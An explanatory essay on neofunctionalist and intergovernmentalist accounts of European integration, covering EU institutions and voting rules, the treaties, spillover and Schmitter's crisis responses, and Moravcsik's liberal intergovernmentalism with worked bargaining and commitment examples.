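# Neofunctionalist and intergovernmentalist accounts of European integration

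## What the two accounts disagree about

European integration is the process by which European states have put parts of their policy under common rules and institutions. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands began it in 1951 with coal and steel. The European Union that grew out of their treaty now has 27 members. They share a customs union and a single market, and most share a currency. National governments still largely control foreign policy, defence and most taxation.

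Political scientists have argued about the causes of European integration since the late 1950s, mostly in two camps. Neofunctionalists follow Ernst Haas's *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) and hold that integration in one sector creates pressure for integration in others. Intergovernmentalists hold that governments decide the pace and extent of integration and keep ultimate control of it. Stanley Hoffmann argued this in the 1960s, and Andrew Moravcsik gave the argument a new economic basis in the 1990s.

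Much of the disagreement is about what determines whether states that have pooled one sector go on to pool more. States pool a sector when they decide about it jointly, under rules that allow the others to outvote any one of them. A neofunctionalist would look first at how the original step affected the industries, officials and governments involved. An intergovernmentalist would look at what each government wants by the time a second step comes up, and at what it can get the others to concede. Schmidt (2024), in *Theorising European integration*, treats this as a dispute about whether the process is run by officials of the common institutions, together with experts and interest groups, or by national leaders bargaining with one another.

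### The institutions and how they decide

The six founders gave their Coal and Steel Community an executive called the High Authority, a council of national ministers, a parliamentary assembly and a court. In 1957 they founded the European Economic Community (EEC) and Euratom, which covered atomic energy. Each had its own executive, called a Commission, but all three communities shared the assembly and the court. A 1965 treaty merged the executives and the councils. The European Parliament's *The historical development of European integration* (2018) calls the result a victory for the general EEC system over single-sector bodies.

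Today's Commission descends from that merger. It drafts and proposes the Union's laws, and it has one member from each state, who takes no instructions from the government at home. The Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, votes on those proposals. The European Council is a separate body of heads of state or government, who decided at a Paris summit in December 1974 to meet regularly under that name. It sets the Union's general direction but passes no laws. The same summit led to direct elections to the Parliament, held since 1979, according to the Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Key dates for the EU*. The Parliament now decides jointly with the Council on most legislation. The Court of Justice interprets the treaties and the laws that the institutions make under them, but foreign and security policy is largely outside its jurisdiction.

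A decision is intergovernmental when governments negotiate it and any of them can refuse, and supranational when a common institution or a majority of governments can bind a state that objects. Actual procedures mix the two, most visibly in the Council's voting rules. Under unanimity, any state can veto a decision, but abstaining does not block it. The Council of the European Union's *How does the Council vote?* lists foreign and security policy, enlargement, the long-term budget and the harmonisation of indirect taxes among the matters that governments still decide by unanimity.

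Qualified majority is the Council's default voting rule and covers about 80 per cent of its legislative work. A proposal needs the votes of at least 55 per cent of the states (15 of 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the Union's population. Blocking a proposal takes at least four states, so three very populous ones cannot do it alone. When a proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the Union's High Representative for foreign policy, the required share of states rises to 72 per cent (20 of 27), according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*. A Commission proposal can therefore pass with the support of five fewer governments.

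Qualified majority voting is the standard example of pooling. Ministers still make the decision, but no single minister controls it. Under delegation, governments hand decisions to a body that then acts without asking them each time, as the European Central Bank does when it sets interest rates for the euro and the Court's judges do when they rule. The distinction matters to the dispute because neofunctionalists expect much of the push for further integration to come from delegated bodies, whose staff gain from having more to do.

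Scope and level describe how far integration has gone. Scope is how many policy areas the states have integrated, and level is how much authority the common bodies hold in each. Either can increase without the other, as the main treaties show.

| Treaty | Signature | Entry into force | Change in scope | Change in level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (Coal and Steel Community) | 18 April 1951 | 23 July 1952 | Coal and steel | High Authority, Council, assembly and court |
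| Rome (EEC and Euratom) | 25 March 1957 | 1 January 1958 | Customs union, common market, farming, transport, external trade; atomic energy | Majority voting due to replace unanimity in several areas after a transition |
| Merger Treaty | 8 April 1965 | 1 July 1967 | None | One Commission and one Council for all three communities |
| Single European Act | 17 and 28 February 1986 | 1 July 1987 | Environment, research, regional cohesion, foreign policy cooperation | Majority voting for the internal market; limited legislative powers for the Parliament |
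| Maastricht | 7 February 1992 | 1 November 1993 | Single currency, wider foreign and security policy, justice and home affairs | European Central Bank; foreign policy and justice remain intergovernmental |
| Amsterdam | 2 October 1997 | 1 May 1999 | Coordination of employment policy | Asylum, immigration and border rules move to the Community's institutions |
| Nice | 26 February 2001 | 1 February 2003 | Little change | Majority voting for 27 more policies and measures; new voting weights |
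| Lisbon | 13 December 2007 | 1 December 2009 | Space, sport, tourism, civil protection | Majority voting for police and criminal justice in most cases; a formal right to leave |

The dates come from the European Parliament and from CVCE, a documentation centre in Luxembourg. The two sources differ by two days on when the coal and steel treaty came into force. The date of 23 July 1952 fits better, because the treaty was set to last fifty years and expired on 23 July 2002.

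Early neofunctionalists disagreed about where integration would lead. Haas defined it as a process that ends in "a new political community, superimposed over the pre-existing ones". Leon Lindberg, who studied the young EEC, named no end point. He also wrote only of actors shifting their expectations and activities to a new centre, whereas Haas included their loyalties. Under Lindberg's more cautious definition, the scope and level of integration could rise for decades without producing anything like a federation.

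### What each side expects to find

Each treaty in the table needed the consent of every member state. According to the European Union's *Founding agreements*, the Commission cannot propose a law in a policy area that no treaty mentions. Both facts fit the intergovernmentalist account. The two accounts make different predictions about how the governments came to want what they signed, which their consent alone does not show.

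The two accounts disagree about who starts a new step in integration. Neofunctionalists expect the initiative to come from interest groups that have learned to look to the common institutions for solutions, encouraged by officials of those institutions. Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, describe the Commission as a mediator under whom governments swap concessions in related fields until each feels it has gained something by giving way. Intergovernmentalists expect the initiative to come from governments responding to a new problem from outside, such as unstable exchange rates or the collapse of communism, and they expect the Commission to make little difference to the result.

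Archival evidence that the Commission was active does not settle whether it influenced an agreement. Moravcsik (2005), in *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy*, points out that officials who pressed for a deal may have been decisive, but may equally have been redundant or merely reacting to events. To demonstrate influence, one has to show that the officials had information, expertise or trust that the governments lacked, and that without them the governments would have agreed on something else. Moravcsik finds almost no cases that meet both conditions, apart from parts of the single market programme of the 1980s.

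Neofunctionalists and intergovernmentalists agree that the actors are mostly self-interested and that economic interests matter a great deal, but they disagree about when and why those interests change. Haas reported that membership of the Coal and Steel Community changed how interest groups, and later governments, saw their own interests, and that industries that had opposed integration came to support it. If he was right, the first step toward integration causes preferences to shift. Intergovernmentalists expect such shifts to come from markets or technology rather than from integration, so they would have happened anyway.

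Part of Moravcsik's evidence is that governments' positions relative to one another barely moved in four decades. Germany and Britain favoured freer trade in industrial goods, while France was warier and wanted subsidised markets for its farm surpluses. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all the governments could have moved in the same direction and kept their order. The timing of changes is better evidence, since a preference that changed before the first step took effect cannot be a product of it. Moravcsik argues along these lines that most of the post-war turn towards trade among industrial countries was over well before the EEC had finished cutting its tariffs.

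The two accounts also disagree about how well governments foresee the results of integration. Neofunctionalists expect integration to go further than governments wanted, because politicians make decisions with poor knowledge of the consequences, often against a deadline, and because governments lose control of the institutions they create. Intergovernmentalists expect governments to have foreseen and accepted the important consequences. Even an institution that overrules the governments that founded it can fit the intergovernmentalist account, because governments sometimes deliberately let an independent body enforce their promises to make them more believable.

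The common agricultural policy shows how hard it can be to tell whether governments foresaw a policy's results. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf treated its overproduction and high subsidies as unintended results that then trapped governments. Moravcsik replies that the statesmen knew what would happen and rejected expert advice because lower subsidies were politically unpalatable, particularly in Germany. He adds that negotiating governments often kept the consequences they expected out of their public statements. If so, speeches are poor evidence of what governments intended, and historians need the confidential papers.

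The law offers some support for the intergovernmentalist view that governments can reverse a step in integration. The Lisbon treaty sets out a procedure for leaving the Union in its Article 50, and it allows the members to return powers to the national level by revising the treaties. But every member must agree to a revision, so a government that likes the present arrangement can block its reversal, just as a government that disliked the idea could have blocked its creation. A dissatisfied state acting alone may have little choice but to leave the Union.

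Neofunctionalists expect reversals of integration to be rare because firms and officials will have built their plans around the common rules. Intergovernmentalists can accept that reversal is disruptive, so a lack of reversals alone is not evidence against their account. A case in which governments tried to take back a power and failed would be much stronger evidence against it.

### Why the same outcome can fit both

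If some states pooled coal and, ten years later, rail freight, a neofunctionalist would explain the freight agreement by saying that the coal market could not work properly while each state set its own freight rates. An intergovernmentalist would say that cross-border trade had grown, for reasons unconnected with coal, and that the governments found a freight agreement worth having. Both would have predicted the same treaty, so choosing between them would require knowing whether coal firms asked for the freight agreement, whether states outside the coal scheme wanted something similar, and what ministers expected when they signed the first treaty.

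Moravcsik complains that neofunctionalists long skipped this kind of work. Haas acknowledged that the EEC was less centralised than the Coal and Steel Community, which seems to count against his theory. On Moravcsik's reading, Haas responded by stretching "supranational" to cover any forward movement. Scholars tended to criticise neofunctionalism whenever integration stalled and rediscover it whenever integration resumed. Moravcsik's complaint seems fair, but intergovernmentalists run a similar risk if they infer what governments wanted from the deals they signed, because they will then never find a deal that governments did not want.

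The choice of cases can also bias the answer. Niemann and Schmitter object that intergovernmentalists look mainly at treaty negotiations, as if each repeated the same power game. Governments are bound to be most prominent in those negotiations. Moravcsik objects that neofunctionalists favour cases that support their theory, notably the Court of Justice, where he grants that their claims have held up.

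These writers all have a stake in the dispute. Schmitter helped Haas develop neofunctionalism in the 1960s, and Moravcsik created its main rival, which he still claimed was the "baseline" theory in *Preferences, Power and Institutions in 21st-century Europe* (2018). By 2004, Haas was arguing that no real difference remained between the two theories. Moravcsik took this as a sign that neofunctionalism by then ruled out very little.

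If the difference is real, it has to show in the course of events, since it is rarely visible in the final text of a treaty. Political scientists can look for it through process tracing, in which they follow a single case in detail and check whether each link in a proposed causal chain was present and in the right order. *Efficient process tracing* (Schimmelfennig, 2014) applies this method to the mechanisms of European integration. For a disputed treaty, researchers would have to establish who made the first proposal, what the other governments would have done without it, and which of them later regretted the result.

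A similar question arises about whether an AI pooling arrangement would stay narrow. In such an arrangement, several states would at first share control only of AI computing, development or testing. It might later take on more tasks, gain more authority over its existing tasks, or become a general political union. Evidence that common bodies often add tasks would not show that they tend to become governments.

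## How neofunctionalists say integration spreads

### From Mitrany and Monnet to Haas and Lindberg

Neofunctionalism grew out of the functionalism of the political theorist David Mitrany. He thought that an international body's task should determine its form and membership, so one body might run railways across a continent while another covered shipping worldwide. In the summary of the mechanism that Schmitter (2002) gives in *Neo-Neo-Functionalism*, experts from several countries solve a shared problem, the people who benefit transfer some of their loyalty to the arrangement, and further cooperation becomes easier. Eventually people would expect more from such bodies than from their own governments.

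Jean Monnet, the French official behind the plan for the Coal and Steel Community, started from a single sector for similar reasons. His method relied on a small circle of senior civil servants, officials of the common institutions and business representatives. Political parties and the wider public had little part in it, and Schmitter describes the strategy as a conspiracy to get as far as possible without them.

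Like Mitrany, Haas and Lindberg thought integration would start with technical cooperation. But they looked for a change of attitude among elites (the leaders of unions, industry associations, parties and ministries) rather than among the public, which they assumed would go along. They also confined the theory to regions and treated the staff of the common institutions as having interests of their own. Rosamond (2005), in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, traces much of this to the American political science of the 1950s, which treated politics as competition among organised groups. Haas expected countries with many such groups to integrate more readily than others.

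Haas defines integration as a shift of loyalties, expectations and activities to a new centre whose institutions have or demand jurisdiction over the existing states. Lindberg's definition has two parts. The first is that governments give up the desire and ability to run their policies independently and instead decide jointly or delegate decisions to central bodies. The second is the shift to a new centre that Haas describes, but Lindberg includes only expectations and activities and omits loyalties.

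Leaving out loyalties made the theory easier to test. A steel firm that starts lobbying the High Authority instead of its own ministry has changed its activities, and probably its expectations, but this doesn't show where its loyalties lie. Haas never required people to abandon their national loyalty, and by 1970 he had dropped loyalty from his definition in favour of transfers of authority and legitimacy. The first part of Lindberg's definition is even easier to observe. *Crises and opportunities* (Pan, 2015) builds on work by Lindberg and others to rank policy areas from 0, where governments make every decision separately, to 6, where they make every decision jointly.

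### Functional, political and cultivated spillover

Haas used "spillover" both for further integration and for the pressure that produces it. Later writers divided the pressure into three kinds according to who exerts it. The political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term for one kind, "cultivated spillover", in 1971, and Jeppe Tranholm-Mikkelsen set out all three in 1991.

Functional spillover comes from technical links between sectors. In Lindberg's formulation, governments take an action to reach a goal and then find that they can secure the goal only by taking further action, which creates a need for more. They act to protect what they have already gained, so they don't need to be enthusiastic about European unity. For example, when member states agreed to let people move freely across their internal borders, each came to depend on its neighbours' checks at the external border. That gave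 them a reason to adopt common visa and asylum rules.

Governments have to believe in such a link before they act on it, and they can overestimate how strong it is. Niemann and Schmitter report that the governments overwhelmingly accepted the argument about borders, although Europe's internal borders had always been permeable and removing the checks arguably changed less than people supposed.

Political spillover works through national elites. Firms and unions that fall under common rules begin to organise where officials make those rules. If they find the results useful, they ask for more common policy, and governments then hear the demand from their own constituents. Haas concentrated on these private groups. Lindberg paid more attention to the thousands of national civil servants who met one another and Commission officials in working groups. He expected them to get used to seeking agreement.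 Later writers called this process *engrenage*, after the French word for meshing gears.

Cultivated spillover is the work of officials in the common institutions, who gain power and resources when their tasks expand. They draw attention to links between sectors, build alliances with interest groups and national officials, and broker deals. Nye's term covered links that political actors deliberately create or overstate. Researchers have difficulty distinguishing real technical problems from exaggerated ones because officials will describe both in much the same way.

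Haas at first thought these pressures made spillover more or less automatic. In 1958 he expected a political community to emerge before the end of the EEC's twelve-year transitional period. He also seems to have taken continued economic growth for granted.

### From coal to freight rates

The link between coal and freight rates is the usual illustration of functional spillover. Suppose several states abolish their tariffs on coal but continue to set their own rail rates. A steelworks can buy domestic coal at 60 a tonne or foreign coal at 55 (the figures are invented). If freight costs 10 a tonne for both, the foreign coal is cheaper, at 65 against 70. But if the railways charge 18 for coal that has crossed a border, the foreign coal costs 73, and the steelworks still buys domestic coal even though the tariff is gone.

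This leads to a common freight policy only if the governments care enough about the coal market to repair it, which they may not if industry is switching from coal to oil. The repair must also require common action on freight. Pan describes a test by Arne Niemann, who revised neofunctionalism in the 2000s, under which a functional link is strong when the original goal matters a great deal and governments have no other way to reach it. In this case, they might be able to reach it by banning higher charges for foreign loads and otherwise letting each state set its own rates.

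Somebody then has to press for the change. The steelworks has good reason to, but the domestic mine and the railway both profit from the high rate. If they are better organised than the steelmakers, governments will face more pressure to keep the rate than to change it. The steelmakers may also take their complaint to the national transport ministry, which could settle it with one neighbouring country without involving the common institutions.

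If the complaint does reach the High Authority, its officials have to turn it into a proposal that the governments can accept. The officials may disagree among themselves, or ask for so much that the governments refuse. Even governments that want common freight rates may prefer that their transport ministers run the scheme. That would solve the freight problem without strengthening the High Authority.

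The chain therefore has five links: the governments value the coal market, only common action on freight will repair it, users press for that action, officials broker a proposal, and the governments give the task to the common body. If each link held four times in five, independently of the others, the chain would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The links are not in fact independent, because a severe freight problem would make the complaint, the proposal and the agreement all more likely. Still, Haas could have been right about every mechanism and wrong to think the process automatic. For integration to keep spreading, the chain also has to start again, for instance because common rail rates push traffic onto barges and lorries.

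### Upgrading common interests

Haas distinguished three ways in which negotiators reach agreement. Suppose three governments would accept cuts of 10, 30 and 80 per cent in the extra charge on foreign coal. In lowest-common-denominator bargaining, which Haas considered typical of purely intergovernmental talks, they agree on 10 per cent because the least willing government will accept no more. If they split the difference, they settle in between, perhaps at 40 per cent.

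"Upgrading common interests" means changing what the negotiation is about. A mediator might offer the reluctant government common funds to modernise its railway in return for a deep cut in the charge, which would also give the common body a fund to administer. Haas thought this possible only where the participants "refrain from unconditionally vetoing proposals", which they do because they do not want to endanger what they have already agreed.

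Governments can also trade concessions without a mediator, so a package deal alone is weak evidence for Haas. His claim also requires that the common officials found a package the governments would have missed, and that the package enlarged the common institutions' tasks. Rosamond notes that by 1961 Haas had made the argument conditional. He expected governments to get beyond the lowest common denominator if they had already delegated some authority to an institution with an "inherently expansive" task, meaning one it could not do without reaching into neighbouring fields.

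### Schmitter's alternatives to spillover

During the 1960s, neofunctionalists gave up the idea that spillover is automatic. Philippe Schmitter went furthest, in *A Revised Theory of Regional Integration* (1970). He treated integration as a series of crises and argued that governments reconsider how much to do together after each one. The crises can come from outside or from integration itself. Members may doubt that they are getting a fair share of the benefits, or envy a partner that is doing better. They may also find that they cannot keep one policy area separate from the next, or that they need a common position toward outsiders.

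In this version, spillover is only one of several possible responses. Stumpf's (2010) seminar presentation, *The further development of Neofunctionalism until the early 1970s*, sorts Schmitter's original seven responses by what happens to the scope and level of integration.

| | Scope shrinks | Scope stays the same | Scope grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level rises** | Retrench | Build-up | Spillover |
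| **Level stays the same** | (no name) | Encapsulation | Spill-around |
| **Level falls** | Spillback | (no name) | Muddle-about |

In the freight example, spillover would give the High Authority control of freight and stronger powers. Under spill-around, transport ministers would set up a separate freight organisation and keep control of it. Build-up would give the High Authority more power over coal and steel but none over railways. Under spillback, governments would take back powers they had already pooled. Under encapsulation, they would tolerate the distorted freight rates, perhaps after minor adjustments, and the High Authority would continue as before.

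The meaning of "muddle-about" has changed. It originally meant that officials in the common institutions discuss more subjects but lose power to decide on them. By 2002 Schmitter was using the term for cases where governments keep cooperating without changing the institutions, a meaning that is hard to distinguish from "encapsulation".

Schmitter regards encapsulation as the normal fate of international organisations. Their clients grow used to the service and do not want to risk it for uncertain gains, while their staff prefer established procedures. He argues that members who consider their returns fair have no reason to reopen the arrangement, so a common body that works well may never expand. Moderately dissatisfied members push for new tasks or for more authority to redistribute the benefits, and very dissatisfied ones withdraw.

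### When revised neofunctionalism predicts spread

Niemann added forces that work against integration. One is "sovereignty-consciousness", or opposition to giving powers away that is based on national tradition, identity or ideology. The other is domestic constraint: a government may depend on a coalition partner or a powerful lobby, or its country's economy or legal system may make a common rule unusually hard to adopt. These forces can stall integration or reverse it, so the outcome depends on their strength relative to the pressures for spillover.

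Taken together, the revisions lead neofunctionalists to expect integration to spread under these conditions:

- The member states are democracies with developed, diversified economies, and interest groups can organise freely within and across their borders.
- The first task matters to governments, depends heavily on neighbouring sectors, and leaves decision-makers convinced of that dependence.
- Governments either fail to foresee the later steps or value the first one enough to accept them.
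- Interest groups can see large gains from common policy and have had time to learn how the common institutions work.
- National officials have worked together long enough to trust one another, and the subject has not become a matter of party politics.
- The common officials agree among themselves, have allies among interest groups and in at least one powerful government, and do not ask for too much.
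- Some members are dissatisfied with their share of the benefits, but not enough to leave.
- National resistance and domestic constraints are weaker than these pressures.

Governments that have learned to expect spillover have a reason to refuse the first step toward integration. During the negotiations over the Amsterdam treaty in 1996–97, several governments saw advantages in bringing trade in services under the common trade policy. According to Niemann and Schmitter, they refused partly because they feared that the Commission would then use its new powers to regulate services inside their own countries.

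Past integration may also make further integration more likely. The political scientist Paul Pierson pointed out that four policy areas can form 6 pairs and eight can form 28, so the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of areas. The formula for n areas is n(n − 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of n, not exponentially as Niemann and Schmitter say. It doesn't show how many of these pairs are actually linked, and most may have little to do with each other.

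### Whether the theory still predicts anything

Seven of the nine cells in the table have names, so neofunctionalists have a term for almost anything governments do after a crisis. Moravcsik complained in 1993 that neofunctionalists had revised their theory so often in response to events that it no longer gave researchers any clear direction.

Schmitter replies that his predictions are in the hypotheses about which conditions lead to which outcome, not in the list of possible outcomes, and that a theory of integration should also be able to explain disintegration. He says it would count against his theory if a common body gained powers without any earlier rise in tension, if strains appeared and governments made no attempt to deal with them, or if governments changed their strategies although none of the conditions he lists had changed. He adds that European integration has gone on long enough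 for his conditions to have measurable effects, and that the theory is false if they have none.

This answers the objection in principle, but the theory is still hard to test. Schmitter gives no measure of how much dissatisfaction turns a member from wanting more integration to wanting less, so a researcher can set the threshold to fit the known outcome. He also calls encapsulation the most likely response in any cycle of decisions, and later calls spillover the most likely one once integration has passed its early stage. These statements are compatible only if someone can tell when the early stage has ended without checking whether spillover followed. Niemann's requirement that decision-makers find a functional link compelling carries a similar risk, because researchers may be tempted to infer those beliefs from what the decision-makers did. Schmitter concedes that there are few cases and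 that everything tends to change at once in each of them.

Rosamond offers a different defence, arguing that critics have mistaken spillover for the whole theory, when by the mid-1960s neofunctionalists were mainly asking which background conditions allow it to happen. Haas later claimed that they had correctly predicted that integration would not take hold easily in Latin America. He was already hesitant to apply his analysis there in 1958, so he did not add this limit after the fact. But the prediction was fairly safe, because regional schemes often stall. Haas also said in 1958 that he would readily apply the same analysis to NATO, Scandinavia and relations between Canada and the United States. He did not forecast political union in any of them, but none has developed institutions comparable to the EU's, and a theory of background conditions ought to explain why.

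Parts of the theory have turned out to be wrong, which is a better reason to think it has content. Schmitter admits that neofunctionalists expected new powers to go to the Commission, but many went elsewhere. They also expected public controversy to help integration, but it came late and hindered integration more than it helped. He adds that if economic interdependence decided membership, Switzerland would have joined long ago and Greece would not have. In *Transcending or Descending?*, Lefkofridi and Schmitter (2014) returned to the 1970 model during the euro crisis and gave reasons why the crisis might not be as benign as the model had assumed.

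Comparing sectors within the same group of states is a fairer test than asking whether Europe as a whole moved forward, because background conditions are largely the same across sectors. Niemann and Schmitter contrast the single market programme of the 1980s with the talks on services trade a decade later. Business could easily see what it would gain from the single market and campaigned for it. In the services talks, the rules were obscure and the stakes seemed low, so business gave little support and the Commission had little influence. Neofunctionalists would expect this pattern, but they drew their list of conditions partly from studies of these same negotiations, so the comparison illustrates the revised theory more than it tests it. For an independent test, researchers would have to use other cases and record the conditions before looking at the result.

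## How intergovernmentalists explain bargains and delegation

### High and low politics

After French ministers stopped attending the EEC's Council in 1965, steady progress towards a political community looked much less likely. Hoffmann (1966), in *Obstinate or Obsolete?*, asked why the nation state had persisted in the region where integration had gone furthest. He distinguished low politics, such as tariffs and farm prices, from high politics, which covers security, diplomacy and a country's standing in the world. A government can make up for a loss in low politics with a gain on another issue, but it can't do the same in high politics, because cheaper imports do not compensate a country for losing control of its army. Hoffmann therefore expected cooperation to grow in low politics but not to extend to high politics.

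Hoffmann set a "logic of diversity" against the neofunctionalists' "logic of integration". European states had different alliances and ambitions, so an outside event could divide them as easily as unite them. In the 1960s, for example, West Germany relied on American protection, while President Charles de Gaulle of France wanted a Europe that could act without Washington. *What value does the 'domestic politics' approach add to classical intergovernmentalism?*, a textbook guide from Oxford University Press, summarises Hoffmann's view as sovereignty "tamed" but not superseded. Governments faced more constraints than before, but they still had control of their territory and electoral legitimacy.

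Defence has largely fitted Hoffmann's expectation, but monetary policy has not. Moravcsik points out that farming and monetary policy are among the most sensitive fields of government and also have some of the strongest common institutions. The distinction between high and low politics would predict nothing if a defender of Hoffmann reclassified monetary policy as low politics once governments had pooled control of it.

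Hoffmann was Moravcsik's mentor. In *Liberal intergovernmentalism and its critics*, Kleine and Pollack (2018) trace Moravcsik's emphasis on the persistence of the nation state and the variety of national interests to Hoffmann. In *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration*, Hooghe and Marks (2009) list both men alongside the historian Alan Milward, who argued that integration had rescued the nation state.

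### Where national preferences come from

Moravcsik's version of the theory, liberal intergovernmentalism, divides every major agreement into three stages, in which governments form preferences, bargain over terms, and then design institutions to secure the bargain. "Liberal" refers to a school of international relations that starts from individuals and groups in society and treats the state as their representative.

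In this theory, a preference is a government's ranking of outcomes and how strongly it cares about each. It is more stable than a negotiating position. A government that wants high farm prices may support majority voting when it expects to win the votes and oppose it when it expects to lose, without any change in its preference.

A government's preferences come from competition among domestic groups. When a policy brings large gains to a few firms and spreads its costs thinly over everyone else, the firms organise and the losers mostly do not, so the government hears more from the firms. But it also has to pay for its policies and satisfy voters who want, say, clean air or low inflation. In *Liberal Intergovernmentalism*, Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig argue that economic interests do not always win, contrary to the common reading. They argue that preferences are specific to the issue, so a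 government decides about trade mainly for reasons to do with trade, and about migration mainly for reasons to do with migration, instead of following one general attitude to Europe.

The theory also predicts that this explanation should weaken when nobody can tell who will gain or lose from a decision, because groups then have little reason to lobby and leaders can follow their own convictions. Moravcsik therefore expects ideology to matter most on questions such as the powers of the European Parliament, and least on farm prices.

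Farm policy in the 1960s is his clearest case. Each government's demands matched its farmers' position in the market. Farming employed about 25 per cent of working people in France, 15 per cent in Germany and 5 per cent in Britain. France produced large surpluses and wanted privileged access to its neighbours' markets. German farmers could not compete and wanted high prices behind a protective barrier, while Britain wanted to keep buying cheap food from the Commonwealth.

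The match is looser for the original decision to join the EEC. Jupille and Parsons (2022), in *Was Anybody Ever a Liberal Intergovernmentalist?*, observe that by Moravcsik's own account French farmers seem to have preferred a long-term bilateral deal with Germany, and that French officials had to win them over. If so, the farmers' support shows that the government needed their consent, but not that they caused it to want the EEC. Moravcsik answers that the government was also protecting its budget, because it could not afford to keep subsidising the surpluses itself. This is plausible, but it gives the theory two possible sources for any preference, and Moravcsik has no rule for predicting which will prevail.

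### Bargaining and outside options

Once governments know what they want, the theory explains the terms they reach by how much each needs the agreement. Moravcsik calls this difference in need asymmetrical interdependence. A government's need depends on its outside option, which is what it would get without the agreement, by acting alone or joining a different group.

Suppose two governments, A and B, must divide benefits worth 10 that they can produce by cooperating. Without an agreement, A would get 0 and B, which has another partner available, would get 4. Neither will accept less than this outside option, which leaves a surplus of 10 − 0 − 4 = 6 to bargain over. If they split this surplus equally, A receives 3 and B receives 4 + 3 = 7.

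The equal split follows from a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. The two sides choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over their outside options. If A's share is x, its gain is x and B's gain is 10 − x − 4 = 6 − x. The product x(6 − x) is largest when x = 3.

If A also finds another partner and its outside option rises from 0 to 2, the surplus falls to 4. Each side gets 2 more than its outside option, so A gets 4 and B gets 6. A's share has grown by a third, although the total value of the agreement has not changed. If B's outside option had instead risen above 10, there would have been no agreement, because no division could have satisfied both governments.

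Intergovernmentalists argue that the government that needs an agreement least gets the best terms. Large states often have good alternatives to an agreement because firms want access to their markets, but a small state with little to gain can also hold out for concessions. Governments may threaten to veto a deal, withhold money, or go ahead without a reluctant partner. The last threat works because being left out of a common market may make a country worse off than if nobody had formed one.

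In his 1993 article, Moravcsik described governments as bargaining toward the lowest common denominator. He replaced this model with Nash bargaining in *The Choice for Europe* (1998). In the later model, the other governments can compensate the least willing one for agreeing, so the outcome also depends on how strongly each government wants a deal.

The change also sharpened Moravcsik's disagreement with Haas about mediators. In Nash bargaining, governments find every available gain by themselves, so a mediator has nothing to add. But this efficiency is an assumption of the model, not evidence that mediators are unnecessary. His evidence for that claim is that governments were generally well informed about what the others wanted and could draft their own compromises.

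Jupille and Parsons doubt that governments negotiating a treaty can be so well informed, because a treaty covers many subjects and its effects last for decades. They add that Moravcsik elsewhere explains common institutions by governments' uncertainty about the future. Governments could be both well informed and uncertain if they know what their partners want today but not what those partners will do later. This defence works less well when a government has to predict events twenty years away to estimate what a deal is worth.

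France had the most to gain from the farm negotiations, so it should have had to concede the most. French farmers got access to the German market, and in exchange German farmers got high support prices, subsidies and a long transition. Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig describe this deal as collusion between the two farm lobbies at the expense of consumers, taxpayers and foreign producers. The Commission had wanted a more liberal and centralised policy.

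### Why governments let others outvote or police them

After governments agree on terms, each has to worry about whether the others will keep to them. For example, two governments might promise to stop subsidising their steelworks. If both keep the promise, each gains 5. If one secretly goes on subsidising, it gains 7 and the other loses 2. If both go on subsidising, neither gains anything.

The governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, since 7 is more than 5 and 0 is more than −2. Both can work this out, so neither believes the promise and both end up with 0.

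Suppose they now give a common body the power to detect subsidies and impose a fine worth 4. Cheating on an honest partner then brings 7 − 4 = 3, which is less than the 5 from keeping the promise. Cheating when the partner also cheats brings 0 − 4 = −4, which is less than the −2 from keeping the promise. Both governments therefore have a reason to comply, but each has lost the freedom to rescue a steelworks before an election. A government that values that freedom at 2 still gains from the arrangement, because it gets 5 − 2 = 3 instead of the 0 it would get if both cheated. A government that valued the freedom at more than 5 would refuse, and one could restate Hoffmann's high politics as the set of subjects on which governments value control that highly.

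In Moravcsik's terms, the common body has turned a promise into a credible commitment, one that others believe because breaking it would now be difficult or damaging. He reasons similarly about majority voting, writing in 1993 that governments accept a greater risk of losing individual votes in exchange for more efficient decisions on average. For example, if unanimity lets through only two of ten proposals, and each is worth 3 to a government, that government gains 6. If majority voting lets through all ten, and the government gains 3 from each of eight and loses 4 on each of the other two, its net gain is 24 − 8 = 16.

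The farm policy provides some of his best evidence for this stage, because the two main governments took positions that contradicted their reputations. De Gaulle disliked supranational institutions but insisted on a centralised farm policy, which would bind Germany to buying French produce and secure permanent funding before Britain joined. The German government had a reputation for federalism but resisted majority voting on farm prices, because its partners might vote to lower them.

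This reasoning also suggests when pooling one sector should lead to spillover and when it should lead to spill-around. In the freight example, governments would give the High Authority control of rail rates if each expected the others to cheat on a freight agreement, but would leave the scheme to their transport ministers if they trusted one another to comply.

In *Review section symposium* (Wallace, Caporaso and colleagues, 1999), an exchange about Moravcsik's book, Fritz Scharpf objected that fear of cheating does not explain every act of delegation. When governments set a common product standard, each may prefer a different one, but once they have chosen, none gains by ignoring it. They delegate the details to avoid endless negotiation. This explanation is close to the technocratic one that Moravcsik had treated as a rival to his own. By 2018 Moravcsik had combined coordination and commitment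 in a single theory, which answers Scharpf's objection by making the third stage less distinctive.

He also conceded in 2018 that he had exaggerated how far governments need supranational bodies to solve such problems. Governments have often managed with informal rules and committees of their own officials. Even where the treaties allow majority voting, ministers usually look for a consensus, since any of them might be in the minority next time. This weakens the argument that governments pool votes to bind themselves. But the voting rule may have an effect even when nobody uses it, because a reluctant minister who knows the others could call a vote has a reason to compromise.

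### Fifteen national decisions

*The Choice for Europe* examines five episodes: the Treaty of Rome, the common agricultural policy, the monetary cooperation of the 1970s, the Single European Act and the Maastricht treaty. Moravcsik followed Britain, France and Germany through each, which gave him 15 national decisions. For each stage he compared his own explanation with the main alternatives and asked what evidence would distinguish them.

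| Stage | Moravcsik's explanation | Rival explanations | What he conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Issue-specific interests, mostly economic | Geopolitical interests and ideas | Geopolitics or ideology had an important secondary influence in about half of the 15 decisions |
| Bargaining | Relative need for the agreement | Common officials with better information or ideas | Commission and Parliament officials played a significant part in the Single European Act |
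| Institutions | Credible commitment | Federalist ideology; technocratic management | Germany and other more federalist countries may have sincerely wanted a stronger Parliament for democratic reasons |

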